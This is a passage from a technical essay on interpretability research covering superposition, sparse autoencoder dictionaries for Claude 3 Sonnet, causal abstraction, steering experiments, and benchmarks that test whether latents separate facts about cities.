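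Geiger and colleagues allow for imperfect matches with approximate abstraction, which scores the agreement between two models over a chosen distribution of interventions. IIA is one such score. It can change with the distribution even when the network and the high-level model stay the same. Suppose a researcher draws a base and a source at random, and changes feature 3 in the base to its value in the source by adding or subtracting W₃. Because the features are independent, this leaves the frequency of each combination unchanged, and the score is again 98.9 per cent for features with a frequency of 5 per cent. If the interventions instead start from inputs with exactly one active feature and switch on a second at random, the score is 50 per cent. If the second feature is never a neighbour of the first, the score is zero.

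Training on related features can widen the gap between results on ordinary inputs and results under intervention. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always occur together and on features that never do. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, features that occurred together received perpendicular directions, while mutually exclusive ones received opposite directions. In a network with 20 features in 10 dimensions, the features fell into two groups of ten that occurred together, and the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. The largest overlaps were therefore between features that rarely occur together. These overlaps barely affect a test on ordinary inputs, but they directly affect an intervention that combines features from different groups.

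Features that normally occur together can be impossible to separate for a different reason. When there was too little room for perpendicular directions, the networks placed such features side by side or, if the features were not rare enough, merged them into a single direction. A researcher cannot change one merged feature without changing the other. If a network stored a patient's pain and the nurse's chart entry this way, no intervention on that layer could reproduce the effect of a forged entry.

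### Thousands of dimensions

The layers of language models have thousands of dimensions, which allows much smaller overlaps. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. For any fixed limit ε on the overlaps, the number of directions that fit also grows exponentially with n. By choosing directions at random, one can show that at least about exp(ε²n/4) fit. In 10,000 dimensions, this lower bound is about 72 billion for a limit of 0.1, but only about 500 for a limit of 0.05, which is fewer than the 10,000 perpendicular axes.

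Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. If k features are active in n dimensions and their overlaps have random signs, much of the interference cancels, and the total is of order √(k/n). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. With 300 active features and a hypothetical 10,000 dimensions, the interference in one reading would be about 0.17, compared with 1 for a feature that is present.

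*The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that this estimate covers only one reading, whereas a network takes many readings from the same vector. If the errors of N readings were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be about √(2 ln N) times the typical one. For a million readings that is a factor of 5.3, which would raise 0.17 to about 0.9. An intervention can produce an even larger error, because a researcher or an attacker can choose features whose overlaps all have the same sign. Three hundred overlaps of 0.01 then add up to 3. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model's vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input more than tripled as superposition formed.

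More dimensions also make it possible to tell combinations of features apart. Two different combinations of up to k features can't produce the same state if every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions. The pentagon's five directions lie in two dimensions, so distinct states are guaranteed only when a single feature is active.

Even if each combination has its own state, a readout still has to find the right combination. Shi and colleagues compare two methods. A single linear map that works for every combination of k features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A procedure that searches for an explanation with few active features needs a width of only about k times a logarithm. However, a single layer with a ReLU is much less powerful than such a search.

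Elhage and colleagues use results of this kind to limit how many features a layer can usefully store. If each feature appears with fixed probability p, the number of features per dimension is at most 1/(p ln(1/p)), up to a constant factor. For features that occur once in 1,000 inputs, that is about 145 features per dimension, ignoring the constant. A layer therefore can't usefully store exponentially many features, even though it has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, unless the features become rarer as their number grows.

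### Mechanisms that share weights

A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, and superposition can make the mechanisms for different features share neurons and weights.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so with two neurons per feature the network could handle only 20 features. Each neuron helped compute the absolute value of a single feature when the features were always present, but of many features when each was present in one input out of 1,000.

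In one pattern in these networks, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its value to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so A's output is correctly 1, but B's output wrongly rises by 4. A second neuron suppresses this error. Someone who switched off the second neuron to find out what it does would see B's output go wrong whenever A is present, even though the task doesn't connect A and B.

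*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs networks that compute far more features than they have neurons. The task is to detect every possible pair among m features, for example "the text is French and contains a date". A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active exactly when at least two features in its subset are present. To detect French text with a date, the network averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both features, which are all active if both are present. If the text is French and contains a poem but no date, only the few of these neurons whose subsets also include poetry are active, so the average stays close to zero.

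If the input features are in superposition, this takes roughly √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of m^(2/3), but one of its theorems proves √m. Errors would grow from layer to layer in a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce them. A network of width d can then compute with about d^1.5 features per layer if few are active at a time. Fixing one neuron's value in such a network slightly changes the result for every pair in its subset, so the neuron isn't specific to any one pair.

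They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairs readable without training. A researcher may therefore be able to read a feature from a network's activations even if the network never uses it, so only an intervention can show whether it does.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to prove a lower limit on the number of neurons needed to compute features. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange a million features in any order, depending on its weights. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least 18.5 million bits to specify one. A square matrix of 8-bit weights needs about 1,520 neurons on each side to hold that many bits. In general, computing m′ features takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, whereas representing them can take as few as log m′.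 Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons.

This limit is compatible with the pair detector of Hänni and colleagues, which computes more features, because the limit applies to networks that can be set up for any task in a large family, while detecting all pairs is one fixed task. For general computations over many layers, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the d^1.5 features of Hänni and colleagues with the nearly d² of Adler and Shavit, who get the higher figure by applying a threshold after each stage.

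These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network to compute 100 features with fewer neurons than features. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. The best solution without superposition had about 26 times as high a fourth-power loss. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but in this experiment whether it did so depended on how the loss treated large errors.

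Shared weights also make a network harder to explain as a whole. The pentagon connects feature 1 to feature 3 with a weight of −0.809, although nothing in the task relates them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly call such connections interference weights and describe them as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to giving a general account of a model's circuits.

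### Are language models in superposition?

Showing directly that a language model is in superposition would require listing its features and finding more of them than dimensions. Nobody has such a list, and researchers don't agree on what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

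The evidence is therefore indirect. Elhage and colleagues point out that polysemantic and single-purpose neurons often occur in the same layer of real networks, as they do in the toy models. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Language models also store information about people mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and rare features like these gain most from sharing dimensions. These observations fit the superposition hypothesis, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" which of their results generalise to real networks.

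Perpendicular features can also produce polysemantic neurons, as in the equality network. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and others showing that these neurons can arise by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity, even if the layer has enough dimensions for all the features. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore can't distinguish these cases from superposition.

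SAEs seem to offer more direct evidence. Templeton and colleagues found millions of latents in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, many of them easy to interpret. However, researchers choose the dictionary size in advance, and Templeton and colleagues assumed superposition when they designed the method. Hänni and colleagues consider it unclear how strongly the success of SAEs supports the superposition hypothesis. As a further reason for caution, Shi and colleagues mention that SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

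The same reservation applies to attempts to measure superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calculates an effective number of features from how an SAE's activity is spread over its latents, then divides it by the number of neurons. Five equally active features in two neurons give 2.5, and any value above 1 indicates superposition. The reliability of the result depends on how well the latents match the features.

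Some researchers question the assumptions behind the superposition hypothesis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) departs from the idea that each feature is a single direction, and without that idea, one can infer little about the number of features from the number of directions. Hänni and colleagues leave open whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse. If most features were active most of the time, the argument that rare features can share dimensions with little interference would not apply to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

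## The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary: latents as the low-level variables

A rotation changes a layer's axes but cannot give it more axes than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many times more latents than the layer has dimensions, which suggests a way to get separate clusters back. Researchers could treat each latent as a low-level variable and give each concept its own latent or small set of latents. If one latent represented a patient's pain and another represented the entry on the nurse's chart, the two concepts would have separate clusters even though their directions overlap in the layer.

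Templeton and colleagues built some of the best-known dictionaries of this kind, with up to 34 million latents for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### How an SAE rewrites a layer

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the strength of each latent from the layer's activation x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

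x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here the encoder reads latent i along the direction eᵢ, the decoder writes it along the direction dᵢ, and bᵢ and c are learned constants. The code is the full list of strengths. The encoder has the same form as the readout in the toy models of superposition.

Training reduces the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|,

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so training favours codes in which few latents are active, and λ sets the balance between the two. The factor |dᵢ| closes a loophole. Without it, the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The calculations below assume that every dᵢ has length 1.

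### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues used activations from the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. It is smaller than the layers of neurons that feed into it, so training the dictionary on it takes less compute. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

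*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three SAEs and calls a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary therefore has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many that are known to work. Some of the latents counted as dead may just activate rarely. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably fail this test even if it worked perfectly.

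All three reconstructions explain at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. It is hard to say how good that is, because nobody knows what an SAE should find. Templeton and colleagues use the training loss as a rough guide to how interpretable the latents will be, but in one case a different sparsity penalty improved their measurements and made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they don't know.

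### What the latents respond to

One latent in the largest dictionary is strongly active almost only when the text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. At lower strengths it responds to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no variable for "the text is about the bridge" must therefore choose a threshold, and the variable will be less reliable near it.

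Another latent responds to errors in code. It is active when a Python function uses the misspelt variable name "rihgt", and for the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not for the misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. A third latent is active for functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another function that adds.

Most of these latents do not closely match any single neuron. The researchers sampled latents from the smallest dictionary and found that 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. The latents were also easier to interpret. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict activity on new text, and the latents scored significantly higher on average.

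Templeton and colleagues tested whether the latents also affect behaviour by steering the model, which means fixing one latent at a chosen value at every position in the text and letting the model continue. When they fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The table gives some other results, with the chosen value as a multiple of the latent's highest observed value.

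| Latent | Value | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | 3 | Continue after a correct addition function | An invented error message |
| Errors in code | −5 | Continue after the function with "rihgt" | The output that correct code would give |
| Addition | 5 | Give the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 | "3", with the explanation that the function adds |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | React to a user who claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" | Extravagant praise of the user's genius |

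### What steering shows about the dictionary

The results are good evidence that these directions influence the model as their labels suggest, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary as a whole can replace the layer's own variables.

This follows from the way the steering works. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction error x − x̂. They change one latent in the reconstruction and then add the error back unchanged. If the latent's strength goes from fᵢ to v, the new activation is

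x̂ + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ + (x − x̂) = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Steering one latent only moves the original activation along one direction, because the reconstruction cancels out. The result would be the same if the other 34 million latents were useless. An SAE that explained 1 per cent of the variance could pass the same test if it contained this direction and gave this latent the same strength.

A further difficulty is that Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a latent outside its observed range to get interesting behaviour, perhaps because related latents normally become active together and they changed only one. At about 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. When Geiger and colleagues construct a match from interchange interventions, they define the map from low-level to high-level values only for low-level values that some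 input produces. By that standard, a bridge latent at ten times its maximum corresponds to no high-level value, so the resulting behaviour can neither confirm nor refute a high-level model.

Researchers can also find directions more simply, by taking the average activations on a few texts with a concept and subtracting the average on a few texts without it. Templeton and colleagues tried this for seven concepts that they had successfully steered with latents. The simpler method worked about as well for two of them and failed for the other five. In most cases they used only one or two examples per concept, and they note that the method might do as well as latents or better with more examples.

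Switching latents off avoids the problem of extreme values, since most latents are off most of the time. The model completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". The five latents that most reduced its preference for Sacramento over Albany when switched off represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California and Los Angeles latents had little effect when the question was about the greatest rival of Bryant's team, as one would expect if they represent steps in the reasoning.

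The most active latents were a poor guide to these steps. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th. Across this sentence and one other, the correlation between a latent's activity and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. Removing a latent shows only that it contributed to this answer. To test a high-level model with a variable for the state, one would have to replace California with another state and check whether the model names that state's capital.

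### Perfect reconstruction is not enough

Geiger and colleagues treat the search for modular features as a search for a bijective translation, and they mention SAE outputs as an example of features spread over overlapping sets of neurons. An SAE with reconstruction error can at best be an approximate translation, because its code doesn't contain all the information in the activation. One might therefore hope that an SAE without reconstruction error would be an exact translation.

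Even a dictionary that reconstructed activations perfectly would not be a bijective translation if it had more latents than the layer has dimensions. A bijective translation must give different activations different codes, and every combination of latent values must correspond to some activation. Perfect reconstruction guarantees the first condition but not the second.

The pentagon makes this easy to see. The numbers that follow are calculations from the definitions, not measurements of a trained SAE. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores five features along the five directions W₁ to W₅, and only one feature is ever present, always at strength 1. An SAE has five latents that write along these directions, and its encoder computes

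fᵢ = ReLU(1.447 Wᵢ·x − 0.447).

If feature 1 is present, x is W₁ and latent 1 has the value 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Latents 2 and 5 receive an input of 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and latents 3 and 4 receive negative inputs, so all four are 0. The decoder returns exactly W₁. The same holds for the other four features, so this SAE reconstructs its data without error.

Suppose a researcher sets latents 1 and 3 to 1 and the others to 0. The decoder produces W₁ + W₃, which equals 0.618W₂. The encoder maps this state to a code in which latent 2 is 0.447 and all other latents, including 1 and 3, are 0. Of the 32 codes in which each latent is either 0 or 1, only six stay the same after decoding and re-encoding: the all-zero code and the five codes with a single active latent.

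An ordinary interchange intervention can have this problem. If the base contains feature 1 and the source contains feature 3, copying latent 3 into the base creates the code with latents 1 and 3. Both runs are normal, and each latent has a value it often takes, but the combination has no activation of its own.

The same argument applies beyond the pentagon. An encoder that takes n numbers as input can produce only a surface of codes with at most n dimensions, however many latents it has. Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions in Claude 3 Sonnet. If it were 10,000, the largest SAE's codes would form a surface of at most 10,000 dimensions in a space of 34 million dimensions.

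We could make the translation one-to-one by restricting it to the codes on this surface, but then the latents would not qualify as separate variables, just as the two summaries of the board's votes did not.

### How one latent changes the others

The same definitions also give the size of the side effects. If we change latent i by Δ and decode, the activation changes by Δdᵢ. When the encoder reads the new activation, the input to latent j has changed by

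Δ(eⱼ·dᵢ),

which is Δ times the overlap between the direction that reads latent j and the direction that writes latent i. In the pentagon SAE, switching on latent 1 raises the input to latent 2 by 0.447 and lowers the input to latent 3 by 1.171. If latent 3 was at 1, it is now off.

Overlaps are much smaller in a layer with thousands of dimensions, but steering uses large values of Δ. Suppose a latent's highest observed strength is 20 and a researcher raises it from 0 to 200. If a second latent's reading direction has an overlap of 0.05 with the first one's writing direction, the second latent receives an extra input of 10, which could be enough to switch it on.

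Whether such a shift matters depends on the later layers, which read the activation and not the code. If they read a concept along roughly the same direction as the encoder, their reading of it shifts too; otherwise, the shift may be only an artefact of the encoder. A researcher can't tell which is the case from the SAE alone.

In one respect, the problem is worse in the pentagon than in a large language model. With about 300 active latents, 600 dimensions can be enough to give each combination its own activation, and large language models have more than that. Different sparse codes may therefore remain distinguishable in a large model, although a one-layer encoder won't necessarily recover them. This supports a limited kind of translation, in which researchers change a few latents at a time and keep the total number of active latents small.

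### The same problem in category theory

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, reach the first of these two results more abstractly, using category theory, which describes mathematical structures through the maps between them. In their version of causal abstraction, the key question is how the values of single concepts combine into a joint state, and they distinguish three cases.

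If two concepts line up with two neurons, a joint state is a pair of values, one for each concept, and the model is called a strict monoidal functor. If the two concepts lie along perpendicular directions tilted from the neurons' axes, pairs of values still match joint states one to one, but only after a rotation, and the model is a strong monoidal functor. If three concepts lie along three directions in a plane, every triple of values still gives a joint state, but different triples can give the same state, and the model is only a lax monoidal functor.

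Englberger and Dhami say an SAE should provide a strict causal abstraction of the network, which is itself lax, so that researchers can set each concept separately.

Their description leaves out a condition that this goal needs. In the layer that stored tone, formality and questions in two neurons, a question of strength 1 produces the same state as tone at 0.6 together with formality at 0.8. A map that reads tone from the state would have to return 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If the strengths can be any real numbers, as in Englberger and Dhami's example, the same argument applies to every pair of tone values. A consistent map would then have to return the same answer for all of them, so it would contain no information about tone. The strict model they describe can therefore be informative only if some combinations of concepts never occur. Sparsity can provide this restriction,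 but then it has to be part of the definition.

Englberger and Dhami also present their examples as strong abstractions that are not constructive, which would refute Beckers and Halpern's conjecture. It seems doubtful that the examples are strong abstractions if the low-level variables are the neurons. A strong abstraction would need hard interventions on the neurons that set one tilted coordinate and leave the other free, and no such interventions exist.

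### The reconstruction error

The three SAEs explain at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent in the reconstruction error. Since variance is a squared quantity, the typical size of the error can be up to about 59 per cent of the typical variation in the activations. The later layers of Claude 3 Sonnet also receive this error, but no latent represents it.

Researchers who want to use the latents as low-level variables can either delete the reconstruction error or keep it. If they delete it, the model continues from the reconstruction alone. The latents then account for everything that passes through the layer, but the model may behave differently from the original. If they keep the error, as Templeton and colleagues did when steering, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody intervenes, but some of the layer's causal effect passes through the error, which the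 latents don't account for.

Causal abstraction allows researchers to ignore a variable, but under the definition by Geiger and colleagues, they must then connect its causes directly to its effects. In the network for the larger of two numbers, dropping the third neuron meant that the output took the sum of the two inputs directly. If we drop the error in the same way, the output depends on both the latents and the whole input text, which reaches it through a direct link that bypasses every concept. The resulting model is exact, but it explains only the part of the behaviour that doesn't use this link.

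To measure the effect of deleting the error, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Variance explained is not a good substitute for this test. For example, one direction in a layer might have a variance of 99 and no effect on the output, while another has a variance of 1 and determines the answer. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction would explain 99 per cent of the variance but destroy the behaviour, which an SAE that explains only the other 1 per cent would preserve.

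Some evidence suggests that the error is more than harmless noise. Templeton and colleagues mention that Wes Gurnee found interesting effects in 2024 when he removed the part of the activation that SAEs leave unexplained. In the title of his post, he calls SAE reconstruction errors "(empirically) pathological".

Part of the error comes from the training loss itself. Suppose a single feature of strength s is present. The SAE can reduce its loss by choosing the latent's strength f to minimise

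(s − f)² + λf,

and the minimum is at f = s − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so in this idealised case the latent is always 2.5 too low. (They scaled the activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, which gives a typical length of 100 in a layer with 10,000 dimensions.) A feature of strength 10 has a latent at 7.5, and the missing 2.5 is in the error. A feature weaker than 2.5 has no active latent at all.

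This effect, known as shrinkage, also interferes with interventions. If a researcher changes the latent in this example from 7.5 to 0 and keeps the error, a quarter of the feature remains. An output that depends on whether the feature is present at all might not change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature plays no role. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs, whatever the size of the dictionary, and they point to several newer designs that try to reduce it.

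### Concepts without a latent

A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept the model clearly has. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary.

The missing concepts tend to be rare. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers compared how often each word occurred in text similar to the training data with whether the dictionary had a latent for it. A word was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, this threshold is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents.

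The reconstruction may still contain the concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with a latent for places in New York state. This is enough to rebuild the activation, but Buffalo would also need the latent for New York state, and Chicago the latent for large cities. New York City's cluster of latents would therefore overlap with the clusters for Buffalo and Chicago. This is the same problem that features have in the neurons, and the latents were supposed to solve it.

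Larger dictionaries would give more concepts their own latents, but Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They estimate that finding all the features in all layers with their method would take much more computing power than training the model. Enlarging a dictionary can also split one latent into several. The single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so a concept's cluster depends on the size of the dictionary.

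### Different dictionaries, different causes

The choice of training method can also change what the latents appear to do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a single word or its variants. Setting such a latent to zero should make the model less likely to produce that word.

They tested SAE latents layer by layer in six language models. Setting a latent to zero significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, but the effects were often small. The score changed by more than 0.1 for 58 per cent of the latents for numbers, but for only 13 per cent of the latents for ordinary nouns. Many of these words evidently reach the output by other routes, which could include other latents, the reconstruction error and later layers.

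The size of the effect also depended on the SAE family, a set of dictionaries trained with the same recipe. Cho and colleagues report that even on the same base model, latents from the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families were important for their words, while latents from the LlamaScope family were largely redundant. With LlamaScope, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. The families' different activation functions don't explain this result, because changing only the activation function reversed the difference. Cho and colleagues regard the rest of the training recipe as the remaining possible explanation.

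In causal abstraction, a match between latents and a high-level model is therefore a claim about a network together with a particular SAE. A researcher might find with one SAE that a model doesn't need its latent for a word, and find the opposite with another. Clear labels on the latents don't rule this out, and neither do good scores on the common tests, since, as Shi and colleagues noted, almost random SAEs do nearly as well on them.

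## Facts about cities: changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Some language models can give both the country and the continent of Paris. Researchers use pairs of facts like this to test whether latents provide the separate clusters that neurons lack. They intervene to change the country, for example from France to Japan, and check whether the model still places Paris in Europe. Then they change the continent and check whether the country stays the same.

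The high-level model behind this test has one variable for the country and one for the continent, and both depend only on the city. Neither causes the other, so changing Paris's country to Japan must leave its continent as Europe. If a network computed the continent from the country, this high-level model would be wrong, and no choice of clusters could pass the test.

### The RAVEL benchmark

The test comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The test applies interchange interventions to part of the activation at the city's name, with one city in the base prompt and another in the source prompt.

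The benchmark averages two scores. The cause score is the share of interventions after which the chosen attribute takes the source city's value. The isolation score is the share after which the other attributes keep the base city's values. If the two cities differ in every attribute, leaving the activation unchanged gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, and a perfect swap of the whole activation gives the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a method has to score well above that to show that it separates the attributes at all.

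Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta. The table gives each method's average scores in per cent, first on entities absent from its training data and then on entities from that data in new prompts.

| What the intervention replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons selected by a learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
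| A subspace found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace found by DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The comparison between latents and neurons isn't quite fair. Huang and colleagues selected latents by correlation, using a classifier that predicted the attribute, but selected neurons by training on the interventions themselves.

Part of the difficulty also seems to come from the network itself. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The best method's isolation score for country rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, so the attributes become easier to separate as the model processes the name.

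Even a perfect score would not establish a constructive abstraction with all six attributes, because DAS searches for one attribute's subspace at a time here, and the subspaces for two attributes need not be perpendicular. Separate clusters would require a single rotation that gives every attribute its own coordinates.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the same kind of selection to latents as to neurons. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has limited recall of geography. They removed cities with names longer than one token and cities whose country or continent the model couldn't correctly identify, which left 40. These cities give 1,600 combinations of base and source for each attribute. They used 70 per cent of the combinations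 for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing.

They compared four publicly available SAEs:

- OpenAI's SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each activation.
- Joseph Bloom's SAE has the standard design.
- The first SAE from Apollo Research was also trained to preserve the model's output.
- The second Apollo SAE was trained to preserve the activations of later layers as well.

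To select latents, Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask with one adjustable number mᵢ per latent. The new value of latent i is

(1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) × base value + σ(mᵢ/T) × source value,

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the mask so that the model gives the right answers after the intervention. Meanwhile the temperature T falls, which pushes each σ towards 0 or 1, so that in the end each latent either keeps its base value or takes its source value. A mask over neurons served as the baseline, and DAS as the upper reference.

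The table gives the average of the accuracies for country and continent, in per cent.

| Variables | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, output | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
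| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

The OpenAI SAE does as well as the neurons, and the other three do worse. With 320 test cases per attribute, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

The accuracies for country and continent suggest that neither the neurons nor the best SAE separates the two facts much, although the overall score of about 72 looks respectable. To change the country in layer 1, the mask replaced 89 per cent of the neurons, and the country was right in 96 per cent of cases and the continent in 46 per cent. To change the continent, it replaced 12 per cent of the neurons, and the country was right in 97 per cent of cases and the continent in 48 per cent. We would expect roughly this pattern if the mask swapped nearly everything in the first case and nearly nothing in the second, because the continent is still right whenever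 both cities share one. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern, with continent accuracies of 51 and 49 per cent.

Reconstruction error explains some of the lower scores. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction and changed nothing else, the model answered only about half of the questions correctly. With the OpenAI SAE it still answered 95 per cent correctly, so lost knowledge can't be the main reason for that SAE's score. (For the second Apollo SAE the figure is 1 per cent or less, which is hard to reconcile with its 86 per cent accuracy on the country after an intervention.)

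The DAS scores may be too high because the test pairs, though new, use the same 40 cities as the training pairs. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions per layer, and a linear function can generally assign any labels to 40 points in 768 dimensions. DAS is more constrained, since its interventions must work in the rest of the network, but having so few cities still gives it a lot of freedom. On RAVEL, the better version of DAS scored 5.5 points lower on unfamiliar entities.

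### What SAEs have to find without labels

In defence of SAEs, DAS learns from examples labelled with the right answer for each intervention, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore call DAS a "skyline", a ceiling for methods without such labels.

Country and continent are especially hard to separate without labels because, in ordinary text, Paris is always in both France and Europe. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argue that testing whether two concepts vary independently requires seeing one change while the other stays the same. In an SAE's training data, the country changes within Europe, but the continent almost never changes within a country.

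A sparse autoencoder's training loss can even be lower when a single latent represents both country and continent. Suppose the activation for Paris contains a component for France and a perpendicular component for Europe, each of strength 1. With two separate latents, the activity penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points along both has a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ, with the same reconstruction. A dictionary with one such latent per country would describe the data well, but replacing its latent for France with the one for Japan would also change the continent represented for Paris from Europe to Asia.

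This defence explains the gap between SAEs and DAS. But Chaudhary and Geiger selected neurons and latents with the same kind of mask and the same labels, so the defence doesn't explain why the neurons, which nobody trained to be interpretable, did as well as the best of the four dictionaries.

### Dictionaries built with labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, asked what a good dictionary built with labels could achieve. They also used GPT-2 small, but the model's task was to work out which of two people receives something, as in the earlier example of Mary, John and the drink. They described each prompt by three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which name comes first.

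Their supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for the recipient "Anna" is the average activation over all prompts in which Anna is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

overall average + recipient direction + giver direction + order direction.

To change the recipient from Anna to Mary, one subtracts Anna's direction from the activation and adds Mary's. Makelov and colleagues compared this edit with replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that has the new value. The two interventions led to the same prediction in more than 80 per cent of cases for every attribute and every part of the model tested.

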